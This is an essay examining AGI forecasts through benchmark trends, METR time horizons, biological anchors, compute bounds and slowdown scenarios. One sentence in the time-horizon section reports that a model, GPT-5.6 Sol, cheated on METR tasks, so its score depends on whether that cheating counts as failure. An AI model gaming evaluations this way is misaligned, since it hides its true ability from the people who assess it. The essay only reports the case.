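Todd traces the errors to two causes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress, but on a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

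That second mistake grows quickly with time. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who adds two points a year expects 14% after five more years. If the *odds* of solving a problem double every year, the score after those five years is 57%. The same curve flattens near 100%, where each further point takes more improvement. This could partly explain why forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified, although Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling.

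### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters, but she soon considered her forecast for 2026 much too low. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The trend since 2019 would have taken the time horizon from about 5 hours to a little under 20, and she had added a few hours in case growth had sped up (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

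In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the longest tasks. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

Cotra's new guess is also a forecast, so it does not prove the old one wrong. Deciding between them will be hard, because a numerical limit is of little use once the test can no longer measure the quantity it limits. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is unsettled. The model falls below Cotra's January range if METR counts cheating as failure and above it under the other two scoring rules.

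LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, which is shorter and easier to measure. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events) 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

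The horizon only appeared to double in 18 days, because METR was measuring a model that Anthropic had already built. Forecasters who rely on published results start from an out-of-date figure, and the error is largest when progress is fast. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, was on track.

### Where AI has been slower than forecast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described faster progress than almost anyone else expected. It was a guess at the most likely course of events, not an upper limit on the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months,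 and at 75% it would take 16.

The average hides large differences. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's. But revenue exceeded the scenario's predictions, so *AI 2027* would have been a poor upper bound on revenue, although it held on average. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

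The 80% time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters published. That curve contained an error, however, and growth closely matched the curve their model should have produced, at 1.04 times its pace.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", reports that this has held. People adopted AI faster than expected, but a tool can spread quickly and still be used for too little work to show up in national statistics. Most LEAP forecasts had AI assisting with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

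Forecasters have had fewer surprises of this kind in robotics. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded AI researchers' forecasts for the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. By 2023 AI could write high-school essays, but folding laundry remained unsolved. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, and found that researchers' expected date had moved later for 15.

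AI also still falls short on some creative work. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a list of predictions that gave each kind of task an easy version and a hard one. AI could probably already make a passable visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how the story goes, but it clearly could not yet turn one paragraph of instructions into an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the best in the genre. The verdicts came partly from two AI models, which gave matching answers.

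### Which limits have deserved trust

Forecasters have underestimated AI most on tasks that a model does entirely on a computer and that a program can score. This pattern predates reasoning models. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected much lower scores on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading than language models went on to achieve. The superforecasters were furthest off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of scientific publishing, and to a lesser extent in economic indicators.

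One likely reason is that a company can improve a benchmark score on its own. It can train a model on similar problems, check the answers automatically and repeat the process thousands of times a day. A robot has to handle real plates, and a change in national output requires millions of businesses to reorganise. Revenue is an exception among the economic measures, perhaps because AI companies can earn a lot from a few uses, such as programming, long before most businesses change.

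Forecasters should therefore trust a limit on robots or national output more than a limit on a test score. However, limits on robots and output are little help in estimating the earliest date for AGI, which does not require a robot and could arrive years before it measurably affected national output. Limits on progress in mathematics, programming and research would restrict that date more directly, but forecasters have the worst record in those areas.

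The length of the period also matters, because a limit can be correct for that period and fail soon afterward. This happened with the two-year limit on Winograd schemas and the July 2025 limit on Millennium problems. Neither limit implied how soon AI would exceed it. A forecaster who had assumed that either would continue to hold would have been wrong within about a year.

### Which forecasts people remember

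A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression, that people overestimate AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Olympiad had come true. The other four overestimated how fast AI would advance, including Elon Musk's prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

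Prominent predictions tend to be extreme, and many come from people who sell AI. Todd found that company leaders were usually somewhat too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Underestimating progress attracts less attention because people rarely announce what they think AI can't do, and may forget that they thought it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of people who insist that "no one ever denied" that AI could achieve its latest feat, although they had denied it themselves.

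Forecasts fixed in advance and graded together avoid most of this selection, but grading them before their period ends can introduce another kind. A predicted limit can fail at any time but can only be confirmed at the end of its period, so an early grading can find failures but no confirmed successes. Forecasts of benchmark records have the same problem, because records never fall. When Todd graded forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, a record could already have exceeded its forecast, but one still below its forecast could yet rise before the year ended.

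AI still passed the forecasts for FrontierMath by a wide margin. The survey of 421 people deserves extra weight because Epoch AI graded it after the deadline. Its median forecast was clearly too low on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and about right on two.

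## How much progress AGI still requires

Nobody can check an estimate of how much progress AGI still requires until AGI arrives, whereas Epoch AI could check forecasts of benchmark scores as soon as 2025 ended. Forecasters have based their estimates on the amount of computation it took to produce human intelligence in nature, on measured trends such as the time horizon, and on lists of what AI still does badly. Some of these estimates give only an upper bound on the progress required, but the earliest possible date for AGI depends on the lower bound.

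### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra reasoned that nature produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, so if engineers find a process at least as efficient, they will need no more than that.

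The amount depends on what one counts. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, though the figure could plausibly be a hundred times lower or higher. Someone who is 32 years old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes about

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took a very long time to find. To include that search, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at any one time performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, and that evolution ran for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

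10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

About two thirds of her weight went to estimates between these two, which assumed that developers would train a model roughly as powerful as a brain with the methods of 2020:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example measure how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take months when it plans a research programme. If each example takes a day instead of a second, the requirement grows 86,400-fold. Cotra combined her estimates with the growth she expected in spending, chips and methods, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

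The evolutionary figure comes closest to an upper bound on the requirement, although it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved. It is also very loose. GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷ FLOP, so training compute would have to grow 10¹⁴-fold to reach the evolutionary figure, which would take 20 years at fivefold growth a year. The lifetime figure is not an upper bound for current methods, because GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute and GPT-6 Astra more than 900 times as much, and neither could do nearly all the cognitive work people do.

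Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach of using the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs. It argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs hardly helps to estimate how much the other needs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They reached his figure of about 10¹³ operations a second before then, but nobody knew how to turn that power into intelligence. In Yudkowsky's view, the amount of computation AGI needs depends on methods that nobody has discovered yet, so forecasters cannot calculate it in advance.

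Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to bound the date of transformative AI, not to pinpoint it. This defence works only for the latest date. If 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough, AGI should arrive by the time developers can afford that much compute, provided they also find a suitable process. But the upper bound would still be true if AGI needed only 10²⁸ FLOP, which it might. Bounding the earliest date requires knowing the minimum compute AGI needs, which we can't infer from the brain or evolution.

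In 2022 Cotra shortened her forecast, moving her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation, and much of that research gives quick feedback. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, she wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She based that figure on measurements of AI progress and did not need an estimate of the brain's computation.

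### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who lost the 2022 bet, proposed another upper bound in Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023). They asked how much training compute a language model would need to produce writing that nobody could tell from a person's.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Part of its average error is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, ε, shrinks as training runs grow. ε also measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model from a human writer, so after *n* tokens the judge has *n* × ε units of evidence. The judge needs ln 20, or about 3 units, to reach odds of 20 to 1, so the model passes for human over roughly 3/ε tokens.

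DeepMind's measurements on its Chinchilla models imply that, for training compute *C*,

ε ≈ 1,070/*C*^0.154

A scientific paper might have 10,000 tokens. The next table shows the compute a model would need to pass for human over that length. People need more text than an ideal judge would to tell the model from a human.

| Text the judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training compute needed |
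|---|---|
| The same | 4 × 10⁴² FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Each tenfold change in the judge's skill changes the compute requirement by a factor of about three million. The lowest figure is twice the size of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible in 2030, and the highest exceeds the estimate for evolution. A forecaster can't simply choose the human judge, because a hurried reader may accept a paper whose proof is wrong. The formula comes from training runs of less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so all three figures extrapolate far beyond them. With Epoch AI's default assumptions about growth in compute and methods, the approach gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033.

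Like the biological anchors, the calculation gives an upper bound on the compute required, since a model whose writing nobody could distinguish from a scientist's could do a scientist's written work. But AI can do that work without passing for human. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct proof whether or not it reads like a person's, and the mathematical results of 2026 came from models that do not pose as human. The better such training works, the further the actual requirement may fall below the compute needed for perfect imitation.

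### Choosing a threshold on the time horizon

Instead of estimating compute, forecasters can extend a measured trend until it reaches a level they think is high enough. The AI Futures Project did this with the time horizon, and its members disagreed about what time horizon AI would need to fully automate coding. When Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one, he shortened the distance by 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at 3.6 months per doubling.

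Larger disagreements come from different views of what a long task consists of. A year-long software project might be a series of week-long pieces connected by notes, tests and a plan. If so, an AI that can reliably do the pieces and correct its own mistakes needs few new skills to do the whole project, and a threshold of weeks or months may be enough. Others may think a year-long project mostly tests abilities that a week-long one hardly requires, such as deciding what is worth building and noticing months later that an early design was a mistake. They will want a much higher threshold, and may doubt that success on METR's tasks is enough evidence at any length.

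One could also argue that no finite threshold is right. People can work on projects of almost any length, given enough time and colleagues. An AI that could do everything people can do would then have an infinite time horizon, and AGI would be infinitely many doublings away. That does not make AGI impossible, because the doublings can get shorter. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many take only

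3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

With the same speedup, 34 doublings take 35 months instead of more than ten years. A forecaster who defines AGI as an infinite horizon therefore gets a date that depends almost entirely on the assumed speedup. If the doublings never get shorter than some fixed length, the horizon never becomes infinite, so this definition gives no date for AGI.

The opposite worry about finite thresholds is that the horizon could pass all of them without AGI. METR chose tasks that it could specify and score. If AI could do a thousand years of such work but still could not choose a promising research question, the tasks would have failed to measure an ability that AGI requires.

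The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more general problem that no measure of AI has units that each represent the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such units, we cannot say how far AI has come, so claims such as "AI is halfway to AGI" cannot be supported. This is less of a problem for forecasts of when a trend will reach a threshold, because the trend only has to continue on its own scale. But the forecaster still has to choose the right threshold and cannot determine it from the scale.

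### METR's capability update of November 2026

By late 2026 METR's old tasks had become too easy to measure the time horizons of the best models. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements, under a title that described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". They kept the basic design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment.

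The length of the computer-checkable tasks that AI models can finish has kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026, The Information) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. That is much faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first published, but slower than the 89 days METR found for the period since 2024 with the earlier tasks.

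A rough check gives nearly the same rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. A 40-hour week is 4.5 doublings longer. GPT-6 Astra came out 17 months after o3, so each doubling took 3.8 months.

The results were weaker on tasks where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can barely clear the bar and still not be useful.

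The comparison with the previous year may be more informative. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations that year, so models have since improved a great deal at a task that offers no automatic feedback. But two ratings are too few to estimate a doubling time, and nobody knows how many more such improvements it would take to produce a good research director. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

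Even the week-long horizon is uncertain, because researchers rarely time people on the longest tasks. METR's earlier collection had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in the task lengths could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same correction might raise the 80% horizons by about 20%.

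*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to account for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

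Even an error of a factor of 2.3 has little effect on the date of AGI, because it equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. Going from a working week to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, so the error would put the date between 16 and 24 months away. A bias in how METR assigned tasks could matter more. If it gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

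### Benchmarks and real work inside AI companies

An AI with a week-long horizon should be able to take over much of an AI researcher's day. Ramez Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the actual horizon is far shorter. At 80% success, he found that the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as those on real work for the same models.

Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his central estimate for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The curve in the original *AI 2027* scenario was also more than 110 times too high for both companies.

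Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra gives a rough check on whether estimating them this way explains the gap. With the steepness of METR's curve set to 1, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 10 hours, which is still 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

The figures for OpenAI come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes some of the results behind them. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. In September, Fortune (2026) had reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least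 one human intervention.

If the 46% applies to a three-hour task, the logistic curve through that point and Naam's 80% at 12 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. METR's week is only about 17 times that horizon. The curve is also unusually flat, with agents failing at one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes but succeeding at nearly half of those that take 15 times as long. Length cannot be the main reason for so many failures on short tasks. Missing context, vague instructions or tasks that nobody could do seem more likely causes.

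Naam answers three objections: that the index may be a poor basis for the estimate, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks were impossible. The third could matter a great deal, because if 15% of the tasks were impossible, AI would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a steepness of 1, the measured horizon would be a quarter of its true length. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection, but nobody does this for researchers' everyday requests.

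The human times may also differ, because METR times people who are new to a project. In an early METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own staff take, a 12-minute task might take a newcomer one to four hours. Together with the impossible tasks, this could explain most or even all of the gap, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

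The gap would still matter, because companies employ people who know their projects, and an AI would have to match *their* speed and judgment to replace them. But a constant gap would delay AGI less than Naam's ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate.

Naam finds a growing gap, which would be more serious. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The horizon must double 13.3 times to grow from 12 minutes to a working year, which would take four years at 3.6 months per doubling but almost eight years at 7 months. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish the slower rate. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about why.

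Different rates of progress on different tasks would not be surprising, since companies can train models directly on the kinds of task that benchmarks score. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability since 2024, mostly in mathematics and programming, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Forecasts of when AI will master such tasks therefore should not simply use the doubling time for tasks that a program can score.

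### The receding finish line

Another weakness of lists of what AI cannot do is that they include only the obstacles people already know about. Steve Newman, a software engineer, describes this weakness in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a GPT-4-era essay in Second Thoughts. He argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them, so progress can make the remaining distance look longer.

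His main example is the self-driving car. In 2007, several cars completed a course with simulated city traffic, and driverless taxis seemed close. But solving each problem exposed the cars to the next one. A car had to keep to its lane before it could go onto real roads and encounter blowing rubbish, and it had to cope with rubbish before it could drive far enough to encounter many fire engines. By 2023, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but one had driven into wet concrete, and protesters had discovered that they could stop the cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet.

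Newman thought the same was true of AGI. The tasks that AI had mastered by then needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could have done each in minutes. He compared these successes to a tennis player winning the French Open and Wimbledon, which is no reason to expect that player to win the Tour de France. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* lists work that nobody would yet have thought to give an AI, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds, sorting out a struggling team or writing a tightly plotted novel. Newman concluded that AI was progressing very fast but that AGI was still far away.

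One reader replied that several of these examples depend on what the AI has access to. An AI that could read a team's emails and messages could perhaps diagnose the team's problems quite well, and an AI cannot reminisce with your old friend because it was not there. The reply is fair for those examples but does not apply to the example of the novel.

The effect of hidden obstacles is simple to calculate. Suppose that AGI looks 8 doublings away, but every doubling of progress reveals another half a doubling of work. The 8 visible doublings reveal 4 more, those reveal 2, and so on, so the whole distance is

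8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 ÷ (1 − ½) = 16 doublings

If AGI requires eight more doublings and each takes 3.6 months, reaching it takes 2.4 years. If each doubling reveals that another half a doubling is needed, it takes 4.8 years, and if each reveals another three quarters, it takes 9.6 years. If each reveals a whole additional doubling, AI never gets any closer to AGI.

A forecaster who accepts Newman's argument should include the hidden part of the remaining progress in the initial estimate. Later discoveries should then be as likely to shorten the estimate as to lengthen it, just as the evidence from new feats should balance out on average. In 2026, many of the surprises shortened it. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold, and after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson wrote that AI was closer to fully automating AI research than he had thought. AI has also moved well beyond tasks that take a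 few minutes. The goal can also stop moving further away. Driverless taxis arrived many years late, but Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities.

Newman's argument remains strongest for the tasks AI has attempted least. Developers have watched models write software for years and know in detail how the models fail. They have much less experience with models running a six-month research programme, so any list of the difficulties in that work is probably too short.

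### Abilities that current methods may lack

Some critics think that AI lacks an ability that AGI needs, and that more training of the current kind will not supply it. If they are right, reaching AGI will require a discovery as well as a number of doublings.

Learning from few examples is often proposed as an ability that AGI still requires. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that a high score after enormous practice is little evidence of it. Each visual puzzle in his test, ARC, shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the test-taker must then apply to a new case.

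ARC has been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in 2024. That December, o3 solved 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet's team then released a harder version, of which o3 solved only a few percent, but within a year newer models were solving more than half. Models can also learn from material in their prompts. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

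Inefficient training may also matter less for AI than for people. A company trains a model once and then runs a million copies, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If developers can collect or generate enough examples, as they can in mathematics and programming, AI can reach a high level of skill without learning as efficiently as a child.

The inefficiency is an obstacle where examples are scarce. A scientist may choose a major research direction twenty times in a career and wait years to learn whether each choice was good. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more attempts than that. Cotra's 2020 formula has the same implication, since the requirement grows with the time each example takes. AI could avoid much of this problem if judgment learned on quick tasks carries over to slow ones. The better ratings for evaluation design suggest that some of it does, although METR's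 other results show that the transfer is incomplete.

In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that models also cannot learn on the job. A new employee may be of little use for months and then become valuable through practice and correction, but a model begins each conversation with the same weights. Newman similarly doubted that scale alone would give models long-term memory. Developers have since relied on longer inputs and on notes that agents write for themselves, which let a model remember what it learned during a week-long task. It is less clear that notes can replace practice, because reading about the violin is not enough to learn to play it.

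Showing that AI lacks something AGI needs does not by itself establish the earliest date AGI could arrive. Newman observed that o1's long chains of reasoning required a new training approach and did not come from scale alone. Someone who identified that gap in early 2024 would have seen it filled in less than a year. Suppose AGI needs three more such discoveries, and they arrive at random, one every two years on average. The expected wait is six years, but there is an 8% chance that all three arrive within two. To rule out an early date, critics would also have to show that the discoveries cannot come quickly, even with AI now helping to search for them.

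## Whether decades can remain while progress stays steady

A critic who thinks AI lacks some essential ability may accept every measured trend and still expect AGI to take decades. We can rearrange the earlier formula to calculate how much progress would have to remain for AGI to take that long.

### The distance that twenty years implies

If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR first found, it doubles 34 times in 20 years and grows by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁰. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles 67 times and grows by a factor of about 10²⁰.

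The best models can now manage tasks that take a person a working week. A task 2 × 10¹⁰ times as long would take one person about 400 million working years, or all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers about six weeks. At the faster rate of progress, the task would be long enough to take the same workers more than half a billion years. It would be odd to require an AI to do this much work in a single task before calling it an AGI.

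We can also fix the horizon that AGI requires and ask how slow progress would have to be for AI to take twenty years to reach it.

| Horizon that AGI requires | Doublings from a working week | Doubling time if AGI is 20 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 5.6 | 43 months |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | 27 months |
| 1,000 working years | 15.6 | 15 months |
| 1 million working years | 25.6 | 9 months |

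For AGI to be twenty years away, doublings of the time horizon would have to take more than four times as long as they do now, even if AGI requires a horizon of a thousand working years. Forecasters who expect a twenty-year wait must therefore think that growth in the horizon will slow, that AGI depends on something the horizon doesn't measure, or that ability alone is not enough to count as AGI.

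"Steady" progress here means a constant doubling time. If AI instead gained the same number of *hours* every year, decades would remain without any further assumption. At the current rate, the horizon grows from about 4 hours to 40 in a year, a gain of 36 hours. If it grew by 36 hours every year after that, AI would need another 54 years to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. But the horizon has not grown this way in the past, and equal yearly gains would be a sharp slowdown, since the next doubling would take 13 months and the one after it 27.

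Steve Newman's comparison in Second Thoughts of AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific has the same ambiguity. A speedboat covers the same distance every hour, whereas the time horizon now grows about tenfold a year. A boat that had gone one kilometre and then doubled its total distance every 3.6 months would complete a 15,000-kilometre crossing in a little over four years. The comparison shows that AGI is far away only if the crossing takes many doublings, or if the boat cannot complete it without a new kind of engine.

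### AGI by about 2030 or slower progress afterwards

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and that progress will probably slow if AGI has not arrived by about then. Companies have improved AI by rapidly increasing their computing power and number of researchers, and neither can grow so fast for long. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of people who can do the work. Electricity, chips and money also limit computing power. A large company can afford a $10 billion training run, and perhaps the hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware needed for one ten times larger. The next tenfold increase would cost trillions, so AI would already have to be earning that much unless a government paid.

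The slowdown could be severe. If growth in effective compute fell from twelvefold a year to 1.5-fold, progress that used to take one year would take six. Researchers would also be less likely to discover an entirely new approach in any given year, because they could try fewer things. Todd thought in 2025 that AGI by about 2030 and a slowdown were roughly equally likely, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

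A numerical example shows how this reasoning can produce a late date. Suppose that, starting in 2027, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half in the seventh year, so the median arrival date is 2033. Now suppose the yearly chance drops to 2% after 2030. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 is still 0.9⁴, or 66%, but it then shrinks by only a fiftieth each year, so the median moves to 2044.

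| Yearly chance after 2030 | Median date | Chance that AGI takes more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2033 | 12% |
| 5% | 2036 | 29% |
| 2% | 2044 | 47% |
| 1% | 2058 | 56% |
| 0.5% | 2085 | 61% |

Five forecasters who chose these numbers would agree completely about the years up to 2030, but their medians would differ by as much as 52 years. Events before 2030 would not directly test the number they disagree on.

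One way to choose the yearly chance of AGI after the slowdown is to assume that it is proportional to that year's progress, counted in doublings of effective compute. The slowdown from twelvefold to 1.5-fold growth then reduces the chance from 10% to about 1.7%, close to the 2% in the example. But Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to cut the growth rate of OpenAI's computing power by only about a third. If effective compute slowed in proportion, the yearly chance would fall from 10% to 7%, and the median date for AGI would move only from 2033 to 2034. In this calculation, a limit on computing power delays AGI by decades only if growth nearly stops.

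A slowdown that begins after 2030 may also come too late to delay AGI. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would double 13 times by the end of 2030, growing from a working week to about 200 working years. Anyone who thinks AGI requires a shorter horizon than that would expect it before the slowdown began. At 7 months per doubling, the horizon would reach only 2.3 working years by then. People who expect the older, slower rate to return therefore have more reason to think a slowdown could leave AI short of AGI.

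Todd noted that the sources of progress listed in the 2025 argument were still working in October 2026: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and software that lets models act as agents. Revenue had also grown faster than superforecasters expected. They had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Higher revenue lets companies keep paying for larger training runs for longer. Revenue may still fall short of Todd's median forecast, which was $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year.

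The limit on the number of researchers looks weaker than it did in 2025. METR judges that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that AI may take over much of the research before companies run out of people to hire. The limit on chips would remain, so a slowdown is still possible, but anyone who forecasts a severe one now has to explain why research by AI would not make up for most of it.

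### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, reached a long timeline without assuming that progress would slow. In an older essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he uses "AGI" for AI that can change the world the way humanity did, by learning how to figure things out and then using that knowledge to build powerful things. He expects the first such system to combine a number of significant ideas about intelligence, each on the scale of search or probability. It seemed to him that some of these ideas were still missing. Original thinkers have to find them, often one after another, because one idea may depend on an earlier one. Adding more people speeds this up very little.

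He estimated a 3 to 10% chance that AGI would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45% chance that it would arrive in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He stressed that the numbers were guesses and that he had "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI requires.

He suggested Erlang distributions as the starting point for a more careful model. They describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen one after another. The wait for three discoveries, calculated above with two years for each, follows such a distribution. If each takes ten years on average, the median wait is 27 years. The time horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate throughout that wait, because it would be measuring something other than these discoveries.

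Benson-Tilsen's essay answers an argument by Carl Shulman that resembles Todd's. Shulman pointed out that developers were scaling up computing power four times as fast as they had for most of the history of AI, so they were passing quickly through the amounts that AGI might require. This made its arrival in any one year unusually likely. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would follow if *all* the necessary inputs were growing. But he thought the number of people thinking deeply and originally about intelligence was growing only somewhat, and that many new researchers were working on variations of the same few ideas.

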